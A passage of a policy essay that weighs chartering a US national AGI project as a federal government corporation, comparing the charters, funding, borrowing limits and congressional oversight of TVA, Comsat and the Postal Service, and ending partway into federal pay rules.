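# Chartering a National AGI Project as a Federal Government Corporation: The Trade-offs

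## Government corporations and the debate over a state AGI project

A government corporation is a body that Congress creates by statute to do business-like work for a public purpose. It is legally separate from the cabinet departments and usually earns most of its income from customers, whereas most agencies depend on appropriations (Congress's legal permission to spend public money, normally renewed each year). The United States has used the form for more than a century. The best-known example is probably the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which sells electricity across much of the Southeast.

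Since late 2024, some people in and around Washington have argued that the government should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself, or at least play a large part in building it. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, though writers set the bar in different places. If Congress agreed, it could give the job to a department, pay private labs to do it, or charter a corporation. A charter is a statute that creates a corporation and sets its purpose, powers, board, funding and duties. Three very different charters recur in this debate: those of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) in 1962 and the United States Postal Service (USPS) in 1970.

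### What counts as a government corporation

American law has no single definition of a government corporation. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Corporations* (2011) defines one as a federal agency that Congress sets up for a public purpose, that sells a market-oriented product or service, and that aims to bring in about as much as it spends. Seventeen bodies met that definition at the time. Title 5 of the U.S. Code has a broader definition, which includes any corporation that the government owns or controls.

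The chapter of the U.S. Code that matters most for government corporations' budgets and audits, in Title 31, identifies them only by name, in two lists. Ten are "mixed-ownership" corporations, a class Congress devised for cases where others hold a stake alongside the government, and sixteen are "wholly owned." The lists still include the Pennsylvania Avenue Development Corporation, which dissolved in 1996, and the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development, who counts as a corporation when running the Federal Housing Administration's fund. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has urged Congress to define the class clearly and to create new corporations on standard criteria, but Title 31 still has only the lists. One can therefore infer little about a particular body from the label, and the form of an AGI corporation would depend on its own charter.

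The standard argument for government corporations comes from President Harry Truman's 1948 budget message. He wrote that the form suited programs that were mainly commercial, produced revenue, could at least potentially pay their own way, and had many business-type dealings with the public. He argued that such programs need more flexibility than an ordinary appropriations budget allows. A department has to work within the sum it gets for the year, but a body that sells electricity can't sensibly do that, because a cold winter raises both its sales and its fuel bill, and it needs to spend the extra receipts as they come in. Private firms also find a corporation easier to deal with, because most government corporations can sue and be sued in their own name. A contractor with a grievance can go to court and usually collect promptly, while one who wins against an ordinary agency may have to wait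 for Congress to appropriate the money.

Congress has also created corporations for political convenience, since members find it easier to exempt a corporation than a traditional agency from general management laws, such as the Freedom of Information Act and the limits on federal pay. Some bodies are called corporations but do no business. The Legal Services Corporation and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting rely on annual appropriations, and according to the Congressional Research Service, a principal reason for making such bodies corporations was to insulate them from the central management agencies.

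Both motives would apply to an AGI project. A project that sold access to its models to companies and the public would fit Truman's description reasonably well, but a secret project with the Pentagon as its only customer would not, and its corporate charter would mostly be a way around the usual rules.

The number of government corporations grew mostly during emergencies. The federal government first acquired a corporation outright in 1903, when it bought the Panama Railroad Company. It first used the form on a large scale in the First World War, then created TVA and the Reconstruction Finance Corporation during the Depression and many more corporations during the Second World War. After each emergency, it abolished many of these corporations or folded them into permanent agencies. An AGI corporation that Congress chartered during a race with China would fit this pattern, at least in its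 origin.

A government corporation is part of the government, even if it looks like a business. In *Lebron* (1995), a case about the passenger railroad Amtrak, the Supreme Court concluded that Congress cannot change this simply by writing a disclaimer into the statute. An AGI corporation would therefore have to respect constitutional rights as a government department must, which private labs generally don't have to do.

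Nearly all of these corporations have a board of directors, but whether they need one has long been disputed. Marshall Dimock, an academic writing in 1949, thought a board essential to an authentic government corporation. Harold Seidman, a scholar of public administration, answered a few years later that states require boards so that several owners can have a voice, whereas a wholly owned federal corporation has only one owner. The National Academy of Public Administration took a position close to Seidman's in 1981, arguing that a governing board can cut or confuse the line of authority between the President and the chief executive. That criticism is fair if the aim is presidential control, but anyone who worries about a President directly commanding AGI will see this separation as the main advantage of a board.

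### The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945

By the end of the Second World War the government had so many corporations that Congress wanted common rules for them. The Government Corporation Control Act, which became law in December 1945 and is now chapter 91 of Title 31, set rules for their budgets, debt, bank accounts and audits. Each federal corporation still needs its own act of Congress, because the 1945 law does not let people form corporations by filing papers, as state incorporation laws do.

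Under Section 9102 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, an agency may establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if a law specifically authorizes it. Because the rule covers acquisitions, the Department of Energy could not buy a leading AI lab and run it as a federal corporation by executive order alone. Presidents can use executive orders to set up task forces or redirect laboratories that Congress already funds, but creating a corporation requires an act of Congress.

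A wholly owned corporation sends the President a "business-type budget" every year, which is closer to a company's business plan than to a department's spending request. It sets out the corporation's financial condition, income, expenses and borrowing, along with the capital it will return to the Treasury and any appropriations it needs to restore lost capital. It must also provide for emergencies. The President may change the plan before sending it to Congress with the rest of the federal budget. Congress can then limit how the corporation uses its own money, though the Congressional Research Service found that it seldom does. Seidman described the process as a qualitative rather than quantitative review of a corporation's expenses. The Act also preserves any power a corporation has to make commitments beyond a single fiscal year, which would be valuable when signing contracts for chips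 and power plants. The corporation's inspector general or an outside auditor checks the accounts, and GAO may also do so.

These rules bind only the corporations on the two lists. Congress adds a new corporation by amending the lists, as it did in 2004 for the Millennium Challenge Corporation, which gives foreign aid grants. TVA is on the wholly owned list, although the budget rules don't affect one section of its charter. Neither the Postal Service nor Comsat is on either list. The drafters of an AGI charter would also have to choose whether to list the corporation, and leaving it off would quietly loosen the President's and Congress's control over its budget.

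### Three charters and three kinds of body

Kim Sung-jae's newspaper column *Why we need a TVA for AI* traces TVA to the First World War, when the United States needed material for explosives. It had no access to Germany's advanced method of making ammonia, and the alternative it turned to used enormous amounts of electricity. President Woodrow Wilson therefore started a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to acquire the factories and lease the dam, promising cheap fertilizer and a million jobs. Congress rejected his offer and in 1933 created TVA, a government corporation wholly owned by the federal government.

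Comsat came out of the space race. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, from the research group Forethought, the US government wanted a global satellite system under American leadership, a victory over the Soviet Union, and a way to keep the telephone company AT&T from monopolizing the field. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 provided for a for-profit company with private shareholders and declared that it would not be an agency of the US government, so Comsat was strictly a chartered private company and not a government corporation. Congress has chartered banks, commercial companies and other bodies since 1791, and the Congressional Research Service (2013) listed confusion over which of them are governmental and which private among the problems with charters. Comsat's status was open to the same confusion because the President chose some of its directors.

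The Postal Reorganization Act of 1970 replaced the Post Office Department, a cabinet department, with the Postal Service. The Postal Service is legally an "independent establishment," meaning it is part of the executive branch but outside the departments. The Congressional Research Service still counts it as a government corporation because it sells a service and aims to cover its costs.

| | TVA | Comsat | USPS |
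|---|---|---|---|
| Founding law | 1933 | 1962 | 1970 |
| Legal kind | Wholly owned government corporation | Shareholder-owned company, by statute not an agency | Independent establishment of the executive branch |
| Purpose | Navigation, flood control, power and development in the Tennessee Valley | A commercial satellite communications system, in cooperation with other countries | Mail service for the whole country |
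| Owner | Federal government | Private shareholders, at first including telephone companies | Federal government |
| Board | Nine part-time members, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent; they pick the chief executive | Originally fifteen directors: shareholders elected twelve, the President appointed three | Nine governors, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, plus the Postmaster General and a deputy |
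| Main source of money | Electricity sales and borrowing; in its early decades also appropriations | Sale of shares, then charges for satellite service | Postage and other fees |

Ownership has the most direct consequence for AGI because it determines who controls the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and let whoever holds them run it. The government would own the weights under a charter like TVA's, while a private company would own them under one like Comsat's, with the government's influence from inside limited to a minority of board seats. The Postal Service is government-owned like TVA, but it has a duty to serve everyone, which an AGI corporation might or might not have.

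### How the question reached AI

The present debate dates from November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended that Congress establish a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Security was part of the case for a government role. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) draws on a RAND Corporation finding that private labs may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights without the government's help. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, published the memo *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025), which called for "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project, funding mechanisms, and investment in infrastructure.

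Even some people who wanted a large federal effort objected to the Manhattan Project comparison. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) preferred the Apollo program as a model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. By their estimate, both projects took about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion today, so the disagreement is hardly about scale. They objected that a secret, military-led and centralized project would concentrate power, feed public suspicion of AI and push China toward a militarized race. Apollo was civilian and public, and its technology spread into ordinary use. Their preference is mostly about purpose and openness, which Congress could write into a corporation's charter or leave out. Neither side of this argument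 says much about the organization's legal form. The Manhattan Project was an Army program and Apollo belonged to NASA, an ordinary agency funded by appropriations, so neither is a precedent for a government corporation.

The first concrete step was the Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration launched in November 2025. Led by the Department of Energy, it is meant to join the seventeen National Laboratories, federal supercomputers and large scientific datasets into one AI platform for research. The executive order calls the effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." Benson Pham, in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, argues that it is a laboratory science platform with no mechanism for bringing in the private firms that know how to scale AI. He seems right. The mission put existing public facilities to a new use under an existing department,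 which is very different from chartering a government corporation.

In early 2026, during a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, several industry executives began to talk about nationalization. Alex Karp, head of the data firm Palantir, warned that the government would take over the technology if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and then refused to work with the military. Futurism reported in March that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he had long felt that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project," but that this did not seem very likely on the current path. He offered no plan, and journalists on the *Hard Fork* podcast read his position as opposed to nationalization, at least for now. His remark is still significant because the head of a leading lab treated a government AGI project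 as a reasonable thing to want.

By June the debate had turned to public ownership of AI companies' stock. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026), would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and place that stock in a new sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Ten days earlier, Adam Thierer had made the opposing case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argued that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security, jobs or the sharing of wealth, and that AI is only the latest example. The Sanders bill would make the public a very large shareholder in existing companies but would not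 create an organization to build anything. Comsat, by contrast, had presidential appointees on its board but no government shareholding.

Sanders's next bill, proposed with Representative Greg Casar on September 23, 2026, would instead ban artificial superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The department would be a regulator that approves or refuses other people's systems. Because the bill defines what is banned by the technology and not by its owner, it is hard to see how any public body could build a system that surpassed human cognitive ability.

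The administration, meanwhile, chose coordination. On September 29 executives of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on safety controls and outside audits, and on October 4 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force." The name partly reflects a September 29 order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official writing. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads the force, which includes officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of powerful AI and, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters, to recommend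 what role the federal government should play. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report would be due at the start of February 2027.

That recommendation is the most likely official opening for a discussion of public ownership, but not a very promising one. The topics listed in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, the possible harm from excessive regulation, and whether labs should have a legal duty to report security breaches, but not building AGI in a public body. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* describes an administration that prefers voluntary safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the force had no durable strategy authorized by Congress. She was talking about safeguards, but the lack of congressional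 authorization would also stop the force from setting up a corporation.

Later news has mostly concerned enforcement and prohibition. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate cases involving AI and act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The Sanders-Casar bills (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. By December, Sanders was saying he would revive the legislation in the new Congress in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

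### Proposals for an AGI corporation

No bill or detailed proposal to charter an AGI government corporation has come to light. One may exist, since members introduce several government-corporation bills in a typical Congress and an obscure one is easy to miss. But the prominent proposals of 2024 to 2026 are for a crash program, a regulator, a block of shares or a task force, not a government corporation like the Tennessee Valley Authority that would build AGI.

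Writers use the phrase "TVA for AI" to mean different things. Kim cites the TVA as a precedent for more public involvement in computing capacity, electricity, data and certain sensitive models, and mentions golden shares, which would let a government veto company decisions on safety grounds. His column does not discuss a board, a budget or a statute. In *Manhattan Projects Everywhere*, the blogger justinmc calls for a new TVA to generate electricity, because power supply limits the computing that AI depends on. He thinks the government should own no part of the AI companies.

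Two designs come nearer to a charter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has sketched an investor-owned "AGI Corp" that might have a special charter, making it closer to Comsat than to TVA. Pham proposes a National AGI Consortium with a federal charter. A joint board with a private-sector majority would govern it, and independent auditors and the Defense Department would oversee it. Member firms would match federal money, which would arrive as the project met milestones, and Congress would have to reauthorize the consortium every five years. Pham's main model is SEMATECH, the chip-industry consortium of the 1980s. Its members and the Defense Department split its budget of $200 million a year, and it could not sell semiconductor products. Similarly, the AGI consortium could arrange power and computing and pay for research on safety tests, but it could not develop its own AGI products.

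## Revenue, borrowing and freedom from yearly appropriations

The main practical attraction of a corporation is its greater control over its own money. Under the Constitution, no one may draw money from the Treasury without an appropriation, and most agencies get theirs a year at a time. Federal officials who collect a payment must normally deposit it in the Treasury. A department that sold access to an AI model could not spend the income on more chips unless Congress had authorized it. A charter can change both the yearly funding and the deposit rule for as long as it is in force.

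### How a corporation spends what it earns

Customers pay the corporation for electricity, postage or, in this case, the use of a model. The receipts go into a revolving fund, where they remain available to spend after the fiscal year ends. The charter gives the corporation standing permission to spend from that fund. For example, a 1970 law appropriates to the Postal Service all the revenue it receives, so Congress has not needed to vote on that money since.

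Finally, the charter lets the corporation borrow up to a fixed ceiling, because power plants and data centers cost a great deal before they earn anything. TVA sells bonds to investors, while the Postal Service borrows from the Treasury. Both ceilings limit the debt outstanding at any one time, so a corporation that repays $1 billion can borrow it again.

An agency that depends on yearly appropriations must stop most of its work if the money runs out before Congress votes more. This happened on October 1, 2025, and the shutdown lasted 43 days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, furloughed about 1,400 people. Congress then funded most agencies only until the end of January. The full-year funding bill for the departments of Education, Labor, and Housing and Urban Development, among others, cleared the House on February 3, 2026, four months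 into the fiscal year, by 217 votes to 214, according to LegiScan's *US HB7148* (2026). Post offices stayed open throughout, and TVA kept generating power.

If an AGI project were inside a department, a training run could continue through a government shutdown, because contractors can keep working on money the agency committed earlier. But many federal staff would go home, and the project would struggle to order more chips until Congress acted.

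Congress could free an AGI project from yearly appropriations without creating a corporation. The Bonneville Power Administration, which sells hydroelectric power in the Pacific Northwest, is part of the Department of Energy and funds itself. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists $1.08 billion of capital spending and 64 days of cash on hand. An AGI office in the same department could in principle have the same arrangement, so self-funding alone is a weak argument for the corporate form.

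### TVA's bonds

For its first quarter century, TVA relied heavily on Congress to pay for its dams and power plants, and in the 1950s an unfriendly administration could hold up a new plant by not requesting the money. President Dwight Eisenhower had once called TVA "creeping socialism," but in 1959 he signed the law that set up its current financial structure (S&P Global, 2025). The law let TVA sell bonds backed by its electricity revenue.

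The first ceiling was $750 million. Congress raised it to $1.75 billion in 1966, $5 billion in 1970, $15 billion in 1975 and $30 billion in 1979, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. These changes were simple to make. For example, the key clause of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-139* (1975) replaces one dollar figure with another. Congress has not raised the ceiling since 1979, although consumer prices are now about four and a half times as high. If the ceiling had kept up with prices, it would now be roughly $135 billion.

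The U.S. Code (2024) lists the conditions Congress attached to the bonds. TVA may spend the proceeds only on its power system and must repay lenders solely from what the power business earns. The United States does not guarantee the debt. TVA's rates have to cover operating costs, interest and payments to the Treasury while staying as low as feasible. TVA also had to repay $1 billion of the public money invested in its power plants and pay a yearly return on the balance. It has gone without taxpayer money only in recent decades, although a union official told a TVA listening session in 2025 that it had kept rates low for nearly a century "without taking a dime" from taxpayers.

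The Treasury has little say over TVA's bonds. TVA must give it 15 days' notice of a sale, but needs its approval only for the timing and the maximum interest rate. If the Treasury withholds approval, it must lend TVA up to $150 million in the meantime. After eight months without agreement, TVA can sell enough bonds to repay that loan without approval.

The same law bars TVA, with small exceptions, from supplying power outside the area it served on July 1, 1957, so it cannot expand into the territory of neighboring utilities. If Congress let a public competitor borrow on this scale, private AI labs would probably ask for a similar limit, such as a ban on selling to certain kinds of customers. Such a limit would reduce the revenue that was supposed to repay the bonds.

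TVA has done well under these rules, which let it spend its revenue without a vote in Congress. S&P Global put that revenue at about $12 billion a year in 2025. In fiscal 2026, revenue was $14.2 billion, net income was $2.1 billion and capital spending was $4.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TVA Posts 56% Net Income Gain as Fiscal 2026 Revenue Climbs 4%* (2026).

The board also sets prices. In August 2026 it approved a new rate that will cost data centers about 10 percent more, which TVA (2026) described as one of a series of actions to protect consumers and reliability. WKMS's *Will utility bills rise from data centers?* (2026) reported that the board saw a single slide on the change and approved it without asking questions. A congressional committee might not have examined the change much more closely, but it would have had a regular occasion to ask about it.

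### The Postal Service's losses

The Postal Service has the same basic freedom and a much worse record. The 1970 law required revenue from postal rates, plus any appropriations, to equal costs as nearly as practicable. This worked tolerably well for about 35 years. The Postal Service had losses in some years and surpluses in others, rates rose, and it had no debt at the end of fiscal 2005.

In 2006 Congress limited the Postal Service's price increases to the rate of consumer inflation for letters and other mail that faces little competition. It also required the Postal Service to pay about $5.5 billion a year for ten years toward future retirees' health care, which most employers pay for only as the bills arrive. Mail volume peaked that year and has since roughly halved.

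The Postal Service reached its $15 billion borrowing limit in 2012. That August it missed a retiree health payment for the first time, and it kept missing them for a decade. In April 2022 the Postal Service Reform Act canceled about $57 billion of overdue payments and ended the requirement to prefund retiree health benefits.

Defenders of the Postal Service often blame prefunding for its losses, and the charge did make up most of them through 2016. But the Postal Service has lost more than $31 billion in the four full fiscal years since the relief law. GAO testimony in March 2026, reported in NTD's *USPS Slashes Quarterly Losses by $1.3 Billion* (2026), put net losses since 2007 at $118 billion, with a loss in every year but one. The exception was 2022, when the canceled debt produced a large profit on paper.

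The Postal Service's loss fell to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2026 from $9 billion, on revenue of $82.9 billion. But the *Postal, Paper & Logistics update* (2026) from Quad, the Postal Service's largest customer, notes that workers' compensation expenses fell by $2.4 billion while revenue rose by the same amount. It also notes that volume fell in every category of mail, so the extra revenue came from higher prices. The price of a first-class stamp rose from 78 to 82 cents in July.

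Cash is the more urgent problem. In April 2026 the Postal Service stopped paying its employer contributions to the federal pension system. Daily Voice's *Major Service Changes Could Be Coming, USPS Warns* puts the amount deferred at about $2.6 billion, which the Postal Service still owes. Postmaster General David Steiner told senators in June that "we're basically borrowing money from our retirement plans" to fund current operations, a practice he said should make no one comfortable. The deferral averted a cash crisis expected in 2027. NPR's *Postal Service says its cash crisis is delayed until at least 2031* (2026) gives 2031 to 2034 as the new danger period, while Infobae's *El USPS advierte que cerrará oficinas y reducirá el correo* (2026) interprets the June projections as pointing to 2035 in the base case and 2032 in the worst case.

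The Postal Service has used all of its $15 billion borrowing limit, which dates from 1992. In February 2026 its leaders were again asking Congress to raise the limit, according to Government Executive (2026). They have also asked the postal regulator for more freedom to set prices. Even when the Postal Service has room under the limit, the law lets it add no more than $3 billion of net debt a year.

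Customers fund both TVA and the Postal Service, but TVA's board sets its own prices and its sales are growing. Demand for mail is falling, and a regulator limits what the Postal Service can charge. The Postal Service must also serve every address, although Infobae reports that 70 percent of its delivery routes and nearly 60 percent of its post offices lose money. One option Steiner has put to Congress is to reimburse it for public services that can't cover their costs. Politicians would be tempted to demand cheap access to AGI for schools, hospitals, small firms and every federal agency. If Congress imposed those duties without paying for them, it could put an AGI corporation in a similar position.

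### Comsat's share sale

Comsat needed no public debt ceiling because it raised its capital by selling stock. The 1962 law limited the price to $100 a share and let communications carriers own up to half of the company. In June 1964 Comsat raised $200 million by selling ten million shares at $20 each. Carriers bought half of the shares and the public bought the other half. AT&T took the largest stake, about 29 percent of the company.

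Shareholders, unlike bondholders, can wait for a return, which suited Comsat because it did not yet have a satellite in orbit. Its investors also came in after the government had shown that the technology worked. NASA and the military had already paid to develop the rockets, and NASA had flown experimental communications satellites. Comsat's first satellite, Early Bird, launched in 1965 and closely followed the design of NASA's Syncom. An AGI corporation that sold shares would be asking investors to take on the research risk as well, though investors in private AI labs already do this.

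### What the old limits would buy today

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to spend $856 billion through 2030 on compute, the chips and data centers that train and run AI models. If that covers the five years from 2026, the average is about $171 billion a year, or $3.3 billion a week. Spending in 2026 is presumably below the average, because planned spending grows over time. Anthropic's lease of about 15 percent of xAI's computing power is a smaller comparison, at $15 billion a year through 2029, according to WKMS.

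| Source of money | Amount | Would cover, at OpenAI's planned average | Would cover, for Anthropic's xAI lease alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVA's bond ceiling | $30 billion | About 9 weeks | 2 years |
| Room left under TVA's ceiling, September 2026 | $6 billion | Under 2 weeks | About 21 weeks |
| Postal Service's debt ceiling | $15 billion | Between 4 and 5 weeks | 1 year |
| Comsat's 1964 share sale | $200 million | About 10 hours | About 5 days |

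The amounts are the legal or historical figures, not adjusted for inflation. In today's money, Comsat's share sale raised a little over $2 billion, which would still last less than five days at OpenAI's planned rate of spending. TVA's borrowing ceiling, adjusted for inflation since 1979, would last about 41 weeks. Anthropic's lease alone would use up the Postal Service's entire borrowing limit in a year, and Anthropic pays for much other computing.

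A debt ceiling only has to cover the gap between income and spending, so a fairer test includes revenue. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Reuters, also citing a source, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. These figures scale up a recent period to a full year, so they are higher than what the companies have actually collected. If OpenAI did collect $70 billion a year, that would pay for about 41 percent of its average planned compute, with nothing left for salaries, and leave a gap of about $101 billion a year. Borrowing up to TVA's entire ceiling would cover that gap for 15 weeks, and borrowing up to the Postal Service's would cover it for less than eight.

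Congress would set a new borrowing ceiling for a new corporation. TVA's ceiling is about twice its yearly revenue, while the Postal Service's equals only about nine weeks of revenue. At TVA's ratio, a corporation with $70 billion in yearly revenue could carry nearly $150 billion of debt, which would close the gap for about a year and a half. That might be enough if revenue kept growing as fast as it has lately, but it would fall far short if growth stalled.

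### Whether an AGI corporation could fund itself

A new AGI corporation could not support itself at the start, because it would have no model to sell and its biggest costs would come first. It would need appropriations, Treasury loans or shareholders, and during that period it would have much less independence from Congress than the corporate label suggests. TVA received appropriations for 26 years before Congress let it sell the bonds it relies on today. A corporation that took over an existing lab and its paying customers would be an exception, but that would require a separate and much larger decision about who should own the labs.

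Once the corporation had a good model, it could sell access and borrow against the income, as TVA borrows against its power sales. But TVA is an unusually safe borrower. It sells mostly to 153 local power companies that can't easily switch supplier, and its plants run for decades, so bonds with terms of up to 50 years make sense. AI chips go out of date within a few years, and customers can quickly switch to a rival's model. Lenders would probably want either short repayment terms or a federal guarantee, and a guarantee would put the risk back on taxpayers.

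A secret project would have even fewer sources of independent revenue. If its only customers were the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, its "revenue" would be money that Congress had appropriated to those agencies for the year. A shutdown or budget cut would therefore reach the corporation a few weeks later as unpaid invoices. To fund itself as TVA does, a corporation needs customers outside the federal government, and the pressure to sell to them can pull it away from its purpose.

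A corporation that sold AI able to do most cognitive work might earn far more than it could spend. It would then have no reason to ask Congress for anything, and any limits that depend on its needing money would stop working.

### Is funding outside yearly appropriations constitutional?

The Supreme Court considered this question in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Congress had let the bureau, which regulates consumer lending, draw its money from the Federal Reserve instead of a yearly appropriation. Each year the director requested the amount he judged reasonably necessary, up to a cap that rose with inflation. A group of payday lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, which requires an appropriation before money leaves the Treasury. The federal appeals court in New Orleans agreed in 2022.

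The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is a law that authorizes spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. It need not be limited to one year or name an exact sum. Thomas relied on history, including early statutes under which the Post Office and the customs service paid their costs out of the money they collected. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued in dissent that this reading defeats the clause's purpose of keeping the executive dependent on the legislature for money.

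An AGI charter would pass the majority's test easily if it named customer receipts and bond proceeds as the source and stated what the corporation could spend them on. Its case would be stronger than the bureau's, because funding from customers' payments is a much older practice than funding from the Federal Reserve. But the Court did not decide how vague a purpose can be, so a charter that let the corporation spend on anything "in the national interest" would invite a new case. The ruling also covers only whether Congress may give up the yearly vote, not whether doing so would be wise for something as powerful as AGI.

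### The power of the purse

Critics can fairly say that self-funding removes Congress's strongest regular check on the executive branch while leaving the President's powers intact, including the power to appoint the board and possibly to remove it. An ordinary agency runs out of money if Congress does not fund it, so a bare majority in one house can cut it off by refusing to pass a spending bill. A self-funding corporation keeps operating unless a new law stops it. The President can veto that law, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

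Earning its own money from stamps did not protect the Postal Service from presidential influence. In 2026 Trump signed an executive order restricting mail ballots, and the Postal Service's leader, Steiner, moved quickly to finalize a rule to carry it out. He told the Associated Press that it was not up to him to choose which rules the Postal Service follows (*Trump's mail voting crackdown tests Postal Service leader*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Dozens of Democrats in Congress pressed him to reveal his contacts with the White House. Work on the most disputed element, a government portal for voter rolls, stopped only after the Supreme Court rejected the effort. Trump also influenced TVA, which lost its quorum when he fired three directors. The board he then reshaped moved ahead with an energy plan that favored gas, coal and nuclear power (*The Tennessee Valley Authority's new draft energy plan*,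 BPR, 2026).

Self-funding can even let a President cut off an agency's money without a vote in Congress. In February 2025 the consumer bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next installment. The funding law left that choice to him. Loans also give the executive influence over an agency. When Congress granted the Postal Service an extra $10 billion credit line in 2020, the Treasury used the loan terms to gain access to the Postal Service's contracts with its largest shipping customers. An AGI corporation that borrowed from the Treasury could face the same kind of demand, perhaps for its model weights, while one that sold bonds as TVA does would be less exposed.

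Defenders of the corporate form reply that Congress keeps plenty of power because it can amend the charter, cap the debt and demand a budget every year. The record supports them on the first point. Congress capped the Postal Service's prices and imposed the prefunding duty in 2006, then repealed that duty in 2022. For decades it also required six-day mail delivery through a line in the yearly spending bills, which included a small payment for free mail for blind people and overseas voters. In 2025 it cut the consumer bureau's funding cap nearly in half. But that last change passed because the President wanted it too, and the repeal of the prefunding duty came ten years after the first missed payment, which would be a very long delay in AI.

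The debt ceiling is a better check because it partly restores the old default. When a corporation needs to borrow more, Congress can get concessions by waiting. TVA ended fiscal 2026 with $24 billion of debt and is asking for a higher limit to build plants. Shober argues in *TVA Is Cash Rich, Still Wants Congress to Raise Its Debt Limit*, written for the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, that the urgency is "contrived" and that Congress should not rush. Appalachian Voices concedes in *More guardrails for TVA before it gets to spend more money!* (2026) that $30 billion is below what TVA needs, but wants Congress to first pass the TVA Transparency Act, which would open the board's committee meetings to the public. The House was debating the bill in June 2025, according to the Congressional Record (2025), and campaigners were still asking for it in November 2026. They clearly see the borrowing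 request as their best chance to get it.

TVA's debt ceiling covers bonds, notes and other evidence of debt, but the law deals separately with leases. In the early 2000s, TVA raised money by leasing out some of its turbines and leasing them back, and it did not count the proceeds against the limit. This gap would be much wider for an AGI corporation because AI developers already rent a large share of their computing. The corporation could sign a lease like Anthropic's every few months and owe tens of billions of dollars a year without touching its bond ceiling, unless its charter counted long-term leases as debt.

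Yearly budgets are the weakest of the three, because Congress seldom uses them to limit a corporation's spending. The yearly vote on ordinary agencies' funding is also a limited check. It works only if a majority is willing to use it against the President, and it lets Congress stop useful work over unrelated disputes. Depending entirely on appropriations is as real a danger as weak control by Congress. In 2025, for example, Congress took back money it had already approved for public broadcasting.

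The debt ceiling would constrain the corporation most while it was losing money and least once it had a very capable and profitable model, which is when most people would want Congress to have the most control. Congress could keep some of its old leverage by setting an end date on the corporation's permission to spend, as Pham's consortium would need reauthorization every five years. If Congress did nothing, the corporation would have to stop spending, however much money it had. The term would have to be long enough for the corporation to order chips and finish a training run, and short enough that the members who approved the project would still be in Congress to judge it.

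## Pay, hiring and purchasing outside the usual federal rules

Even a corporation that controls its own money would be slow to hire researchers and buy chips and electricity under the rules that bind an ordinary agency. A charter can lift most of those rules, but TVA's record suggests that writing the exemptions is easier than using them fully, because Presidents and public opinion can restrain the corporation.

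### The rules for an ordinary agency

Most civil servants get their jobs through competitive hiring. The agency advertises a post, rates the applicants against written criteria and gives preference to veterans. It pays most white-collar staff on the General Schedule, which has fifteen grades with ten steps in each, and adds a supplement based on the local labor market. In 2026 that supplement ranges from about 17 to 46 percent, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026).

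General Schedule pay can't exceed $197,200 in 2026, a limit set by the separate pay scale for senior political appointees. In the Dallas area, this limit holds the last three steps of grade 15 to the same pay, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026). Senior executives and scientists can earn up to $228,000 in basic pay and $292,300 in total. Some agencies have looser systems. The Commerce Department merges grades into broad bands, which makes it easier to raise a good employee's pay, but the top band in its *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) still stops at $197,200.

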